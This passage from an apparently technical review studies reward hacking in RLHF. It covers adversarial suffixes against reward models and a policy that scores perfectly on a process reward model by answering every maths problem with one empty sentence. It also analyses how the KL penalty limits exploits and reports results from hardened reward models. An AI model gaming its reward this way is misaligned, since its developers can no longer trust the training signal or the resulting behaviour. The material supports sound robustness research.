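The over-optimised policies in the Adv-RM experiments are closer to real RLHF than TOMPA is, because nobody remapped their text or rewarded them for disagreement. People judged only about a fifth of these policies' attacks successful. In the test with two similar reward models, 1.3% of the policies' responses to new prompts met the strict criterion. Bukharin and colleagues found that the policies often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

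Process reward models fared much worse. *Reward Under Attack* trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the smallest Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%. The problems are very hard for such a small policy, so it could not easily raise its score by solving them.

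To see what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to the AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded versions scored 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from style. The researchers call the remaining 57% a content component, but this doesn't mean correct reasoning, because accuracy hardly changed during training.

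The score from the Qwen process reward model reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and the reward model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding more steps could not raise the score.

The token search had failed on this reward model because it had to leave a flawed solution in place, and the flawed step kept the minimum step score low. The policy, however, could leave out the solution. A reward model that resists added tokens may therefore still be easy to exploit in training, because a policy isn't bound by the constraints that make a suffix attack easy to interpret.

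### What the KL penalty prevents

Gradient-found strings are extremely improbable under an ordinary language model, which is why Li, Wu and Liu argued that a policy would never write them. The usual RLHF objective makes this argument precise. The policy maximises its expected score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a fixed prompt, the best possible policy is

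$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

If a suffix $s$ raises the score of response $y$ by $\Delta$, the odds of the policy writing the response with the suffix instead of without it are

$$\frac{\pi^{\star}(y \oplus s \mid x)}{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \oplus s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is $e^{200}$ times less likely to write a response with the suffix than without it, which is the case for 20 junk tokens with an average log-probability of −10. The suffix is worth adding when the score gain $\Delta$ exceeds $200\beta$, which is 20 points at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 points at $\beta = 0.01$.

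The penalty is much larger for a long string. The best input that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 and scored 1.9 points above ordinary text, so its gain would exceed the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014. If the tokens in TOMPA's 2,048-token responses were as improbable as those in the suffix, their total log-probability would be about −20,000, and at $\beta = 0.01$ they would need a lead of about 200 points to offset the penalty. The penalty therefore works well against long gibberish but poorly against short suffixes that raise the score a lot.

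Training is also protected against short suffixes because the policy has to write one before it can learn from its score. A suffix with probability $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, is far too unlikely to appear among the few hundred thousand responses that an RLHF run may sample. The policy could still get there one token at a time if each added token raised the score enough for training to reinforce it. The length test is evidence against such a path for TOMPA's responses, because their shorter versions scored below GPT-5's answers. Nobody appears to have checked this for GCG suffixes, although scoring a finished suffix after each token would take only 20 forward passes.

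TOMPA removes both obstacles, since it has no penalty and the mapping supplies gibberish from the start. It shows that an attacker can find extreme scores without gradients, but not that a normal RLHF run would find them. The result is more worrying for developers who train with a very small $\beta$, or who train a policy for so long that its samples no longer resemble ordinary text.

The penalty is much less effective against exploits that are already plausible outputs of the starting model. Suppose the model had a one in 3 million chance of answering a maths problem with only the sentence about solving it step by step, a log-probability of about −15. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty for always writing that sentence would be 0.15 points, while the Qwen process reward model would give it a score of 1.0. Extra formatting, repeated prompts and missing punctuation also incur only small penalties.

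### RLHF on hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether adversarial training of the reward model helps in a normal RLHF run that includes the penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of reward model, one without adversarial training and two that combined their adversarial training methods at medium or high strength. The reward models were the same size as the policies, and $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02. Before training, they standardised each reward model's scores on the starting model's responses, so that a wider score scale alone could not move a policy further.

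Policies trained on hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. Drift was highest with the base reward model and lowest with the high-strength one. This would be expected if hardening removes some of the undeserved rewards that pull a policy away from ordinary text. Lower drift could also mean that a policy learned less, so interpreting it requires looking at the quality of the policy's answers too.

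To measure quality, Tamber and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. These are the results for hardened reward models against the base reward model:

| Strength of hardening | $\beta$ | Wins | Ties | Losses | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
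| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the policies trained on hardened reward models won 52% to 54% of the comparisons. Most of the gain over the original chatbot came from RLHF itself. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy trained on the base reward model beat the original in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%, while the high-strength version won 57.7% and lost 37.3%.

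The high-strength reward model was slightly worse than the base model at predicting preferences on held-out data, but policies trained with it did better. This suggests that resistance to odd text helps training in a way that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

The small gains are consistent with the view that a penalised RLHF run seldom reaches the worst inputs, which would leave little damage for hardening to prevent. The training also used a low learning rate and a single pass through the prompts, so a longer run could produce a larger gap. Neither drift nor a judge's preference counts exploits directly, which would require checking the policies' highest-scoring responses for answers that a person would rate as bad.
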